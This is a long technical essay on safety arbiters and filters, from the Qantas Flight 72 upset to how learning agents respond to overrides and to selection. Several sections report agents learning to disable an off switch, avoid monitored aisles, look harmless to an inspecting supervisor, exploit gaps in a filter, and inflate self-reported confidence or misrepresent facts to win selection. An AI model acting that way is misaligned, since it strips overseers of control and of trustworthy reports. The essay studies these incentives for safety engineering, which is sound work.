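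Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify the assumption of independence at the very high levels of reliability that the most critical systems need. At one failure per billion hours, a single machine would run for more than 100,000 years on average before failing.

The question has become practical again because language models make code easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started generating many versions of a program from one specification. Versions from the same model probably have more in common than the programs written by 27 students did.

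### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. Three sensor units reported its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, to the flight control computers. If this angle is too high, the wings can lose lift, so the computers lower the nose when the angle passes a limit.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on the accident, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes how one sensor unit began sending brief false readings, or spikes, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. The other two units worked normally throughout, but two minutes after the spikes began, the computers pitched the nose down hard enough to throw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The accident injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

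For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three readings, which ignores a single wild value. Angle of attack was different because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slipped sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same direction, and the median would have gone with them. The designers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and added three protections:

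- If either reading was too far from the median of all three, the computer ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If a reading stayed too far from the median for more than 1 second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- In normal operation, the computer limited how fast the value it used could change.

At the end of the 1.2 seconds, however, the computer accepted the next average without limiting the change or comparing it with the median. A single spike did no harm, but if the first spike lasted less than a second and another was present exactly when the waiting period ended, the computer used the false reading in its calculation.

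Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulation with a false reading of 50.6 degrees and a true one of 2.3. These average about 26, whereas the ordinary median would have stayed close to 2.3. The computers responded to the average by moving the elevators 10 degrees nose-down, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilot's stick had no effect on pitch.

The redundant computers didn't prevent this because they all used the same flawed algorithm, which made it a common-cause failure among the arbiters. The aircraft had three primary flight control computers, one of which acted as master. Each had two channels that checked each other, with software written by different teams but from the same specification. Two seconds after the first pitch-down, the first computer's channels registered a discrepancy because they had sampled the spikes at slightly different moments. The third computer then became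 master, followed by the second, and the aircraft pitched down again under the second.

The algorithm filtered out almost all the spikes on that flight, and the ATSB found no other such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate within the certification limit for a hazardous failure. Engineers had introduced the gap in the early 1990s while fixing another problem found in flight tests. The investigators concluded that systematically examining all types of input in each mode, and especially in the transitions between modes, would probably have revealed the gap. An arbiter that uses dwell times and hysteresis also has many transitions between modes.

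### Choosing between readings and choosing between policies

Three angle-of-attack sensors estimate the same quantity, so if one differs sharply from the other two, it is probably wrong, and taking the median makes sense. But policies can disagree without any of them being faulty, as with the two that pass the pallet on different sides.

The outlier can even be the only safe candidate. Suppose two learned policies approach the closed glass door at 2.0 and 1.9 m/s, and the baseline, which uses an ultrasonic sensor, proposes to stop. The median speed is 1.9 m/s, so an arbiter built like a sensor voter would discard the baseline as an outlier and drive into the door. An arbiter therefore has to examine the consequences of each action.

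Most arbiters have to make both kinds of choice, because they first need to establish the state. On Flight 72, lowering the nose would have been right if the angle of attack had really been 26 degrees. The protection overrode the pilots as a safety filter overrides a learned policy, but it acted on a false state.

### Defences against five kinds of failure

An arbiter can fail in several ways, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

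| Failure | Example in the warehouse | Defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong state | The arbiter misses a person in the aisle | Separate sensors for the arbiter | More hardware, and a rule for conflicting readings |
| Wrong score | It underestimates a policy's collision risk | A small verified arbiter that tests safety only | Rejects some safe actions |
| Late decision | The order to brake comes after the last safe moment | A separate timer that triggers the baseline | False alarms when a command is merely slow |
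| No decision | The arbiter's program crashes | A safe default when commands stop | Needless stops |
| Corrupted arbiter | A memory error or an attacker changes its output | Several isolated arbiters | Something has to reconcile them |

Separate sensors help only if they fail for different reasons. A second camera beside the first protects against a broken lens but not against low sun. A different type of sensor is better, but its readings will differ from the camera's even when both work, so engineers have to decide how much difference to tolerate.

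A small arbiter is easier to verify because it does less. The safety proof by Bansal and colleagues requires that the check never pass an unsafe action, but allows it to reject safe ones. A check that rejected everything would meet that requirement, so engineers also have to measure how often the arbiter rejects safe actions. The verified property may also be incomplete. For example, both channels of an A330 computer could follow their specification and still accept the second spike.

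A safe default works well where stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two versions of its control program and turned the signals red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much for too long, because the crew could still fly and land using backup procedures. If nine in ten of the warehouse arbiter's failures are crashes and the robot stops safely each time, the rate of dangerous failures drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The default has to come from outside the arbiter, such as from brakes that engage unless a fresh command holds them off.

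With three arbiters voting, two working ones can outvote a faulty one. If each fails independently once in 1,000 decisions, the majority is wrong only about 3 times in a million. If 10 percent of their failures have a common cause, the majority is wrong about once in 10,000 decisions. The voter, the component that counts the votes, becomes the single point of failure. If the arbiters only choose between the learned policy and the baseline, the voter receives three yes-or-no answers, and engineers can test all eight combinations. Voting on steering angles is harder because the angles rarely match exactly.

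Each of the A330's three primary computers compares the results of its own two channels, and the three don't vote. If a computer's channels differ by more than a threshold for a set time, another computer takes over in a fixed order. A shorter time limit would cause more needless handovers, but a longer one would keep a faulty computer in control for longer. Whatever the limit, the comparison can't detect an error that is identical in both channels at the same moment.

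*Multi-agent orchestration*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives similar advice to developers of language-model agents. It recommends a dedicated arbiter for conflicts between agents and an ordered list of fallbacks for each critical agent. It warns that a coordinator that keeps its records only in memory is a single point of failure, because a crash erases them and disrupts every agent at once. It also warns that teams set up fallbacks and never test them. Spare copies of a coordinator protect against crashes and delays but offer little protection against bad judgement, because copies of one model with the same instructions tend to make the same wrong choice.

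### How often language-model orchestrators cause failure

In many systems of language-model agents, one agent, the *orchestrator*, divides up the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. It acts as an arbiter when it chooses between their answers, but because it also plans, it can fail through bad planning as well as bad selection.

The most widely cited data on such systems come from Cemri and colleagues (2025), who sorted failures into 14 types. *Token Coherence* (2026) reports that their dataset contains 1,642 annotated records of agents at work, with failure rates between 41 and 86.7 percent. It attributes 44.2 percent of the failures to system design and 32.3 percent to misalignment between agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports about 42 and 37 percent for the same two categories, perhaps from a different version of the data. *Coordination as an Architectural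 Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a combined 79 percent for the two categories and contrasts these failures with those caused by the limits of the underlying model.

None of these figures is a failure rate for orchestrators. The system design category includes vague role descriptions and missing stopping rules, which are mistakes by the system's builders. Misalignment can occur between any two agents.

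*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) measured the share of failures caused by the orchestrator in four systems, all with GPT-4o in that role. Annotators attributed each failure either to the orchestrator, for planning or assigning work badly, or to an agent carrying out the work, for using a tool wrongly. On average, the orchestrator caused 67.7 percent of failures. At that share, if a system failed on 30 percent of its tasks, the orchestrator would cause failures on about 20 percent of all tasks, far more than the 1 in 1,000 assumed for the warehouse arbiter.

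The paper also found that the orchestrator could compensate for the other agents' errors up to a point. This may partly explain its large share of the failures, since an error that the orchestrator corrects never becomes a system failure, while its own errors often do. Similarly, in the reliability calculation, redundancy removed nearly all the candidates' failures but left the arbiter's. The result comes from four systems and a model released in 2024, so the percentage may differ for current ones. It also depends on annotators attributing each failure to one agent, which is often difficult.

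A finer classification suggests that choosing the wrong final answer is only a small part of the problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines systems in which agents debate, often under a moderator. It identifies 1,702 records in which the structure of the debate caused the failure or made it worse, and attributes the problem in 1,379 of them (81 percent) to the moderator, the hierarchy or the step that combines answers. Some records fall into more than one of its subcategories.

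| What went wrong | Records |
|---|---|
| The group drifted or kept changing direction | 856 |
| The moderator asked the wrong questions or failed to enforce checks | 348 |
| The final step output the wrong answer despite useful signals from the agents | 219 |

The last row is closest to arbitration in the strict sense, and it covers 13 percent of the 1,702 records. A better final selection step would not prevent most of these failures, because the discussion had usually gone wrong earlier. These numbers cover only debates that had a coordination failure, so they don't show how likely a moderator is to fail on a new task.

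Some developers respond by adding more agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes redundancy and consensus instead of improving each agent separately. The benefit depends on how often the agents make the same mistake, as was the case with Knight and Leveson's programs. Debate can make shared mistakes more likely, because agents that start with different answers influence one another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites evidence that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view. According to *ToMAS* (2026), simpler systems generally do better than multi-agent ones when both have the same budget.

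## How a learning agent responds to being overridden

The reliability calculations assumed that each policy was fixed. But when a policy is still learning, every override ends up in its training data, and the policy may learn to ignore overrides, avoid them or depend on them. The outcome depends mostly on the learning algorithm and on what engineers record when the arbiter overrides the policy.

### A model of overridden actions

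Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*, which combines states, actions, rewards and a discount factor with the probability that an action in one state leads to another. It takes for granted that the action the agent chooses is the action that happens. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, dropped that assumption. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one function,

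$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that the system executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without an arbiter, this is just the probability that the policy chooses $a$. If the warehouse robot's policy always proposes to drive fast and the arbiter replaces this with a stop nine times in ten, $P_A$ is 0.9 for stopping and 0.1 for driving fast.

The function takes the whole policy as input, so the model also covers a supervisor who examines a neural network's internal signals before letting it act. It also covers changes that nobody intends as supervision, such as those caused by a faulty motor or by damage the agent has done to itself.

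Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent could earn more reward by reacting to overrides. It could steer towards states where the arbiter interferes less, which they call an *adversarial state incentive*. For example, a robot might take an aisle that the arbiter's camera doesn't cover. It could also change its behaviour to avoid triggering an override in the current state, which they call an *adversarial policy incentive*. Despite its name, the second incentive can produce behaviour that engineers want, such as a robot slowing down near people because the arbiter always stops fast robots. But it can also lead a network to learn to look harmless to the supervisor inspecting it.

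### What four algorithms learn

Three of the four algorithms that Langlois and Everitt studied learn Q-values. After each step, they move the Q-value of the executed action towards the reward plus $\gamma$ times an estimate of what the next state $s'$ is worth. Q-learning, virtual Sarsa and empirical Sarsa, in that order, use these estimates:

$$\max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad Q(s',a'_{\text{own}}), \qquad Q(s',a'_{\text{executed}})$$

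Q-learning's updates use the next action with the highest Q-value, whether or not the arbiter would allow it. If the robot proposes to drive fast and the arbiter makes it stop, the algorithm updates the value of stopping. It therefore learns correctly what each action leads to, but the calculation doesn't include $P_A$. Q-learning ends up with the policy that would be best without an arbiter, and it has neither incentive.

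Virtual Sarsa draws the next action, $a'_{\text{own}}$, from the agent's own policy, even if the arbiter then executes something else. As the policy settles on the actions with the highest Q-values, the result becomes the same as for Q-learning.

Empirical Sarsa updates its Q-values using the next action the system actually executes. Later overrides therefore lower the value of the states where they happen, which creates the state incentive. But the agent still chooses its current action as if that action were certain to be executed, so there is no policy incentive. The algorithm may also never converge. In one example, the arbiter replaces an action only if the policy picks it with certainty, and no policy is consistent with its own Q-values.

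Evolution strategies, the fourth method, test many variants of a policy and move towards those that collect more total reward, without using Q-values. Every override affects that total and therefore the result, so this method gives the agent both incentives.

Suppose the robot can reach a shelf through either of two aisles. A camera covers the first aisle, where driving fast earns a reward of 10, driving slowly earns 6 and stopping to wait earns 2. The arbiter replaces fast driving there with a stop nine times in ten. The second aisle is longer, has no camera and earns 5. These numbers are invented and leave out discounting.

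| Algorithm | Value it gives the first aisle | What the robot learns to do | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | Takes the first aisle and tries to drive fast | 2.8 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | The same | 2.8 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 2.8 | Takes the aisle without a camera | 5 |
| Evolution strategies | No separate value | Takes the first aisle and drives slowly | 6 |

Evolution strategies give the best behaviour here, because driving slowly is the only way to earn more reward under the camera. The same flexibility is a problem when the agent can fool its supervisor. In a test where a supervisor first tried out the policy in simulation, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited a flawed reward outside it. Langlois and Everitt therefore consider agents that ignore oversight arguably preferable, even though they earn less reward.

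*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, showed that an agent using Q-learning learns the same policy whether or not interruptions temporarily hand control to a fixed policy. This property is called *safe interruptibility*. A modified algorithm called Safe Sarsa also has it, but ordinary Sarsa doesn't. Langlois and Everitt credit this earlier result and extend it to overrides that depend on the agent's policy in any way.

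They also corrected an explanation by Jan Leike and colleagues, who had seen the same contrast between Q-learning and Sarsa in experiments and suspected that it came from the difference between off-policy and on-policy algorithms. Off-policy algorithms can learn about one policy while another chooses the actions, whereas on-policy algorithms learn about the policy in use. But virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides. Whether an algorithm ignores them depends on which next action its update uses.

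The same choice came up when an arbiter added the agents' Q-values together. Q-learning's assumption about the next action leads to the egocentric planning that left Pac-Boy waiting in the middle of the maze, while empirical Sarsa's leads to the empathic planning that got it moving again. This creates a conflict for an engineer building a summing arbiter, because empirical Sarsa's assumption makes the sum accurate but also gives each agent a reason to avoid states where the arbiter overrules it.

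### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on two grid worlds that Leike and colleagues had designed. In both, the agent has to reach a goal square. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may stop the agent before it gets there, but the agent can prevent this by taking a detour to press a button that disables the switch. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky stands on the path. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random, so it has trouble reaching the goal. A well-designed agent would not disable the switch or drink the whisky.

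| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm handled both the switch and the whisky correctly, because the supervisor's interruptions and the drunken moves are the same kind of event in the model. Each replaces the agent's chosen action with another. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa leave these replacements out of the calculation, so their agents don't learn to disable the switch or to avoid the whisky. The other two methods count the reward lost through the replacements, so their agents learn to disable the switch and avoid the whisky.

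An engineer can get both right by recording the two events differently in the training data. If the data record the move that the drunken agent chose instead of the move it made, an agent trained with Q-learning learns that "go left" often leads somewhere else when it is drunk, and it avoids the whisky. For the off switch, the data should keep recording the executed action. This works only if the replacement depends only on the agent's choice in the current state, so it wouldn't work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy. The engineer must also decide in advance which overrides the agent should care about, which is hard for kinds of damage nobody has foreseen.

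These results concern what the algorithms learn in the long run. The agents trained for 100 million steps, and individual runs of virtual Sarsa still alternated between disabling the switch and leaving it alone. The researchers also shrank the Whisky-Gold grid to make learning easier. The convergence proofs apply to Q-values stored in a table, whereas most current systems use neural networks.

The proof for Q-learning also requires the system to execute every action in every state repeatedly. An arbiter that always blocks a dangerous action breaks this condition. The agent then never learns what the action leads to, and its estimate of the action's value may stay far too high.

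### When the filter comes off

That gap matters if engineers use a safety filter during training and remove it later, perhaps because it is too slow for the finished product. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect in a two-player version of the video game Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by cutting off its opponent. At each crossing, a *shield* (a filter that removes unsafe options before the agent chooses) calculates how likely each corridor is to lead to a collision within a fixed number of steps. It blocks corridors whose risk is above a limit, but always leaves the safest one open.

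One agent trained without a shield, and three trained with different shields. The first shield, with a risk limit of 1 percent, only blocked actions. The other two, with limits of 1 and 50 percent, also subtracted 100 from the agent's reward for every blocked action. After training, each agent played 1,000 games with no shield and 1,000 with the 1 percent shield.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
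|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalty, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalty, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

When tested without a shield, the agent that had trained with one won 172 fewer games than the agent that had never had one. With a shield, all four agents won about equally often, and the differences were small enough to be chance. The shielded agents had earned more reward than the unshielded one throughout training, but they hadn't learned which actions cause collisions. The policies of a second, more cautious agent, tested at intervals during training on another map, showed the same pattern.

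Engineers have tried several ways to prevent this dependence.

### Penalising overrides

The penalty in the Snake experiment recovered 78 of the 172 lost wins at the same risk limit. Könighofer and colleagues suggest it didn't recover more because the link between cause and harm may be harder to learn from the shield's early penalties. The shield penalises actions that could lead to a collision several moves later, whereas an unshielded agent gets its penalty for the move that ends in the crash.

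A penalty can also depend on how far the filter had to change the action. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. They set the position limits 5 percent tighter than the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes $a$, the agent's reward is

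$$r - \alpha \, \lVert a - \phi(s,a) \rVert^2$$

where $r$ measures how closely the drone follows the path and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The table gives the average total of $r$ for a flight, out of a possible 250.

| Training | Flown with the filter | Flown without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha$ = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
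| Filter, $\alpha$ = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, $\alpha$ = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weak penalty, the drone could hardly follow the path once the filter was turned off. A penalty weight of 10 removed the drone's dependence on the filter on average, but lowered the score with the filter on by about 3 points. Results were also much less consistent without the filter, with a standard deviation of 50 points compared with 14 with it on.

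These totals don't count broken limits. Every version of the drone broke its limits when it flew without the filter, although stronger penalties made this less common. The penalty therefore restored the drone's skill at its task but not its safety, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing the filter even after training with penalties.

The first row shows the reverse problem, where a drone trained without the filter lost about 22 points when the filter came on. On a real drone, a policy trained without the filter or any penalty scored 263.5 out of a possible 375, compared with 316.1 for one trained with the filter and $\alpha$ = 1. Training with the filter also made the commands smoother, because the policy stopped pushing against limits the filter would enforce anyway.

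Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, aimed for an agent that is safe without its filter. Their method, SAILR, compares the risk of the proposed action with the risk of following the baseline policy $\mu$, and overrides the agent when

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ estimates the probability of eventual failure, counting later failures less, and $\eta$ is a tolerance. Because the rule depends on the difference, it doesn't intervene where the baseline would be no safer than the agent. After an override, the baseline takes control, but the agent's training data record the episode as ending there with a reward of −1. All ordinary rewards are between 0 and 1 and some permitted action always exists, so the best policy for this training task never triggers an override.

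Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the trained agent running alone. Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which its total reward in the training task falls short of the best possible, and let $P$ be the (discounted) probability that the policy it is compared with would trigger an override. Then

$$\text{lost reward} \le \frac{2P}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{added failure risk} \le \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

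where the second bound assumes accurate risk estimates and measures the added risk relative to the baseline. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward can be at most 100. If the best policy would trigger an override with a probability of 1 percent, the agent loses at most 2 of those 100 points, plus $\varepsilon$.

The safety bound is harder to use. A tolerance of only 0.001 can add 10 percentage points to the failure risk. To keep the other term below 5 percentage points, the agent must also come within 0.05 points of the best possible total, which engineers usually don't know. A larger penalty for overrides would tighten this term, but it would loosen the bound on lost reward. Experiments on simulated robot tasks are better evidence for the method than the bound is. Wagener and colleagues report that SAILR's final policies performed well and ran safely without intervention in these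 tasks, and that training involved far fewer unsafe runs than with standard methods.

A penalty for overrides strengthens both incentives that Langlois and Everitt describe. The simulated drone could reduce its penalty only by proposing commands closer to those the filter would accept. A warehouse robot could also reduce its penalty by taking the aisle without a camera, and an agent with access to its off switch would have another reason to disable the switch. Penalties are therefore suitable only where behaving safely is the agent's only way to avoid an override.

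### Fading the filter out

Another remedy is to withdraw the shield gradually. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents on six grid tasks with only a partial view of the situation, such as reaching an exit while avoiding a faster robot. Some agents lost their shield abruptly after the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. For others, the shield was active with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so they occasionally experienced the bad result of an action it would have blocked. The table gives the average number of safety violations across the six tasks.

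| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

Even the agents that suddenly lost their shield ended up with half as many violations as those that never had one. In Snake, however, shielded training made the agent worse once it ran without the shield. Differences between the experiments could explain these opposite results. Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after the shield was removed, but the Snake agents had no chance to adapt. Rewards were also rare in the grid tasks. In the robot-evasion task, a random policy without a shield reached the exit about 1 percent of the time, so many unshielded agents never learned the task well. The shield kept episodes from ending early, which gave the agents more chances to find the goal.

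Fading removed nearly all violations, but the agent needed some to learn from. In a simulator, 27 crashes harm no one. A robot that works among people would have to go through the fading in simulation, and its safety afterwards would depend on how closely the simulation matches the warehouse.

### When the filter stays on

If the filter stays in place for good, the agent's dependence on it may not matter. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that learning then loses nothing in the long run, provided the filter is perfect, meaning that it blocks exactly the actions that could make an accident unavoidable. Their theorem has three parts:

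1. The system stays safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks of this kind also converges when its actions pass through the filter.
3. If the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment, then policy and filter together are within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

The third part holds because the agent can get any safe action by proposing it, and can't get any other. The best result from any proposal is therefore the best result available from the safe actions:

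$$\max_{a} Q\big(s, \phi(s,a)\big) = \max_{a \text{ safe}} Q(s,a)$$

Suppose an agent's reward is 10 for driving fast, 6 for driving slowly and 2 for stopping. Driving fast is unsafe, so the filter replaces it with a stop. Proposing to drive fast then earns only 2, and the agent learns to propose driving slowly, which is also the best safe action. If a stricter filter blocked slow driving too, the agent could earn only 2.

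The comparison is with the best *safe* policy. An agent without a filter might still earn the 10 points, so the theorem doesn't rule out a lower score from staying safe. The theorem also applies only if the agent trains with the filter, so it doesn't cover adding one to a finished policy, as was done with the drone that lost 22 points.

The bound on SAILR's lost reward gives a rough estimate of how much an imperfect filter reduces reward. The bound grows with the probability that the filter would override the best safe policy, which is zero for a perfect filter.

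Here the agent's training data record the proposed action, so the agent learns that proposing to drive fast leads to a stop. Recording the proposed action also lets Q-learning avoid the whisky, and it makes the agent take account of every override.

The theorem depends on several assumptions besides some technical conditions, such as a limit on the size of rewards.

| Assumption | Does it hold in practice? |
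|---|---|
| The filter is perfect | Rarely, except for small systems with accurate models |
| Every training episode starts where recovery is possible | Usually, if engineers choose or check the starting states |
| The environment and the reward stay the same | Not if parts wear out, floors get wet or people adapt to the robot |
| The filter stays the same | Not if engineers update it |
| The algorithm converges and tries enough actions in the filtered environment | Proven for Q-values in a table, but usually not for large neural networks |
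| The same filter runs in deployment | Engineers can ensure this |

The first assumption is the most demanding. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method for computing such a filter doesn't scale beyond about six continuous state variables. The warehouse robot's own position, heading and speed account for four, without counting any people in the aisle. The theorem also covers only the final result, not how long training takes.

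Oh and colleagues tested the idea with approximate filters in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In one task, a simulated car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or leaving a walled square. In the other, it had to drive as fast as possible along a circle inside the walls. The agent received 72 sensor readings in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for an exact filter.

Two filters were built around a learned fallback policy. The first used a neural network's estimate of whether the car was still safe. The second simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action only if the simulated car stopped without an accident. Stopping is always safe in these tasks, so this check is reliable as long as the simulation is accurate.

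No safety violations occurred with the simulation-based filter in either task, in any of five training runs. The filter based on the neural network's estimate allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either of two methods that had no filter. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard learning algorithm, and its only safety measure here was that an episode ended after a violation. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits the expected penalty for violations. Agents trained with a filter earned at least as much reward as agents trained with either of these methods. On the circle task, the simulation-based filter gave clearly higher reward than SAC and sped up learning, probably because the car spent less time on driving that would have ended at the wall.

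These results show that a good approximate filter need not impede learning. They don't test the theorem's main claim, because nobody knows the reward of the best safe policy in these tasks, and earning as much as SAC or CPO doesn't show that an agent has reached it. For the filter based on the network's estimate, the researchers also tried several safety thresholds and kept the one with the highest reward and fewest violations, so its results are somewhat better than they would be on a new task. The zero violations come from a setting with fixed obstacles and a simulator that can predict the car's movements, so they are little evidence of safety in an aisle with people in it.

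An imperfect filter can block safe actions or pass unsafe ones. Blocking safe actions reduces reward. Passing unsafe ones is worse when the agent is learning, because an algorithm that finds the best policy for the filtered environment will also find the filter's gaps wherever using them increases reward. If the filter fails to stop fast driving in one corner of the warehouse, the robot gets a reward of 10 there instead of 6, and training will steer it towards that corner. A gap that a fixed policy would hit once in a thousand trips can become part of a learning agent's regular route. Langlois and Everitt cite a similar case with a learned filter, an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which the agent learned to produce adversarial examples, inputs that made the filter misjudge its actions.

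## What agents gain by winning selection

A learning agent that never triggers an override must still beat the other candidates to be selected. In many designs the agents supply the scores that the arbiter compares, and some designs reward or update an agent only when the arbiter picks it. When a design does both, an agent's score forecasts how well an action will turn out and also helps the agent earn reward.

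### Why self-reported scores drift upwards

Suppose two learned policies each report an expected reward for a crossing, from 0 to 10. The actual reward is 8 for the better policy and 6 for the weaker one. The arbiter picks the policy that reports the higher number, breaks ties at random and gives the winner one point.

| Reports (weaker, better) | Weaker policy's points | Better policy's points | Value of the crossing |
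|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 9 and 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average | 7 on average |

As long as the better policy reports a score below the maximum of 10, the weaker one can gain by reporting a higher score. Once both report 10, neither gains by changing its score, and the arbiter can do no better than choose between them at random. A baseline policy that accurately reports a 5 is then never selected.

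Training that never compares forecasts with actual outcomes can inflate agents' forecasts without any intent to deceive. Suppose two agents' crossings are each worth 5, and their forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The higher forecast wins, and it averages 5.56, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If training raises both agents' average forecast to that level and the process repeats, their forecasts will average 10.6 after ten rounds, although each crossing is still worth 5.

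In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models on the choices of simulated audiences. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice. They did the same with election messages and social media posts. Although the models were instructed to stay truthful, the unwanted behaviours they measured became more common in nine of ten cases. Misrepresentation in the sales pitches of one model, Qwen, rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, and disinformation in its posts rose from 1.66 to 3.97 percent. In the one exception, disinformation in the other model's posts fell from 7.78 to 6.64 percent.

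These rates are low. Qwen's new pitches beat its old ones only 50.08 percent of the time, so its misrepresentation rose with almost no gain in winning. The increase is measured against the models before training, so fine-tuning itself may also account for some of it.

Language models also overstate their confidence when they merely read that selection is rewarded. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six agents each propose a source for a web query, knowing that two could be selected. They kept the proposals fixed and asked each model to report its confidence again under different rewards. When only selection was rewarded, reported confidence was 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when the request was neutral. Of the agents eligible to cross the cut-off for selection, 95.8 percent reported enough confidence to do so.

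Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, measured how much overstatement can lower the quality of results. In a simulation with ten agents, three of the weaker ones overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45. Always choosing the agent with the highest claim gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for a random choice and 0.95 for a choice based on true quality. Following the claims was worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 variations, mostly those in which many agents overstated by a lot. A test with real models also found that overstatement lowered quality, but it had only ten tasks. Prakash built the false claims into both tests, so they show how much harm overstatement can do but not how often agents would overstate.

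### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says about votes

Some arbiters take votes instead of scores. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about voting rules that use no randomness, accept every possible ranking from each voter, pick one winner, and let at least three different options win. Under any such rule, either one voter always decides the outcome, or some voter can sometimes get a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking.

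In the points vote used earlier to illustrate the Arrow-type theorem, three agents ranked the actions A, B, C, two ranked them B, C, A, and B won by 7 points to 6. If two of the agents that prefer A move B to last place, B drops to 5 points and A wins with 6. If ties go to A, only one of them needs to do this.

The theorem doesn't establish how often such opportunities arise or how easily an agent can find them. A false ranking that works against one set of ballots can backfire against another. A fixed policy that never adapts its ballot to the results can't exploit such opportunities.

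The theorem does not apply to some useful arbiters. A majority vote between two options, such as the learned policy and the baseline, gives no voter a reason to misreport. Neither does the median rule for choosing a speed, under the conditions given earlier. Obeying a randomly chosen agent also removes the incentive to misreport, but if one agent in five proposes something dangerous, the robot does it a fifth of the time.

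Replacing rankings with scores doesn't help, because Gibbard also proved a more general theorem that covers scores and other kinds of messages. But both theorems assume that agents could have any preferences. Engineers who control the agents' rewards can restrict those preferences by adding or subtracting reward so that each agent earns the most reward by reporting accurately.

### Scoring forecasts after the event

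A *proper scoring rule* compares a forecast with what happened, and gives the best average score to a forecaster that reports its real estimate. One example is the Brier score. If $z$ is the reported probability that a crossing succeeds, and $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is

$$1 - (z - y)^2$$

An agent that estimates the probability at 0.7 can expect a score of 0.79 if it reports 0.7, and 0.75 if it reports 0.9. Overstating the probability by $d$ lowers the expected score by $d^2$.

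This cost may be too small to deter an agent that also gains from selection. If selection is worth $b$ and the score has weight $\eta$, an agent gains by overstating by $d$ to win whenever

$$b > \eta d^2$$

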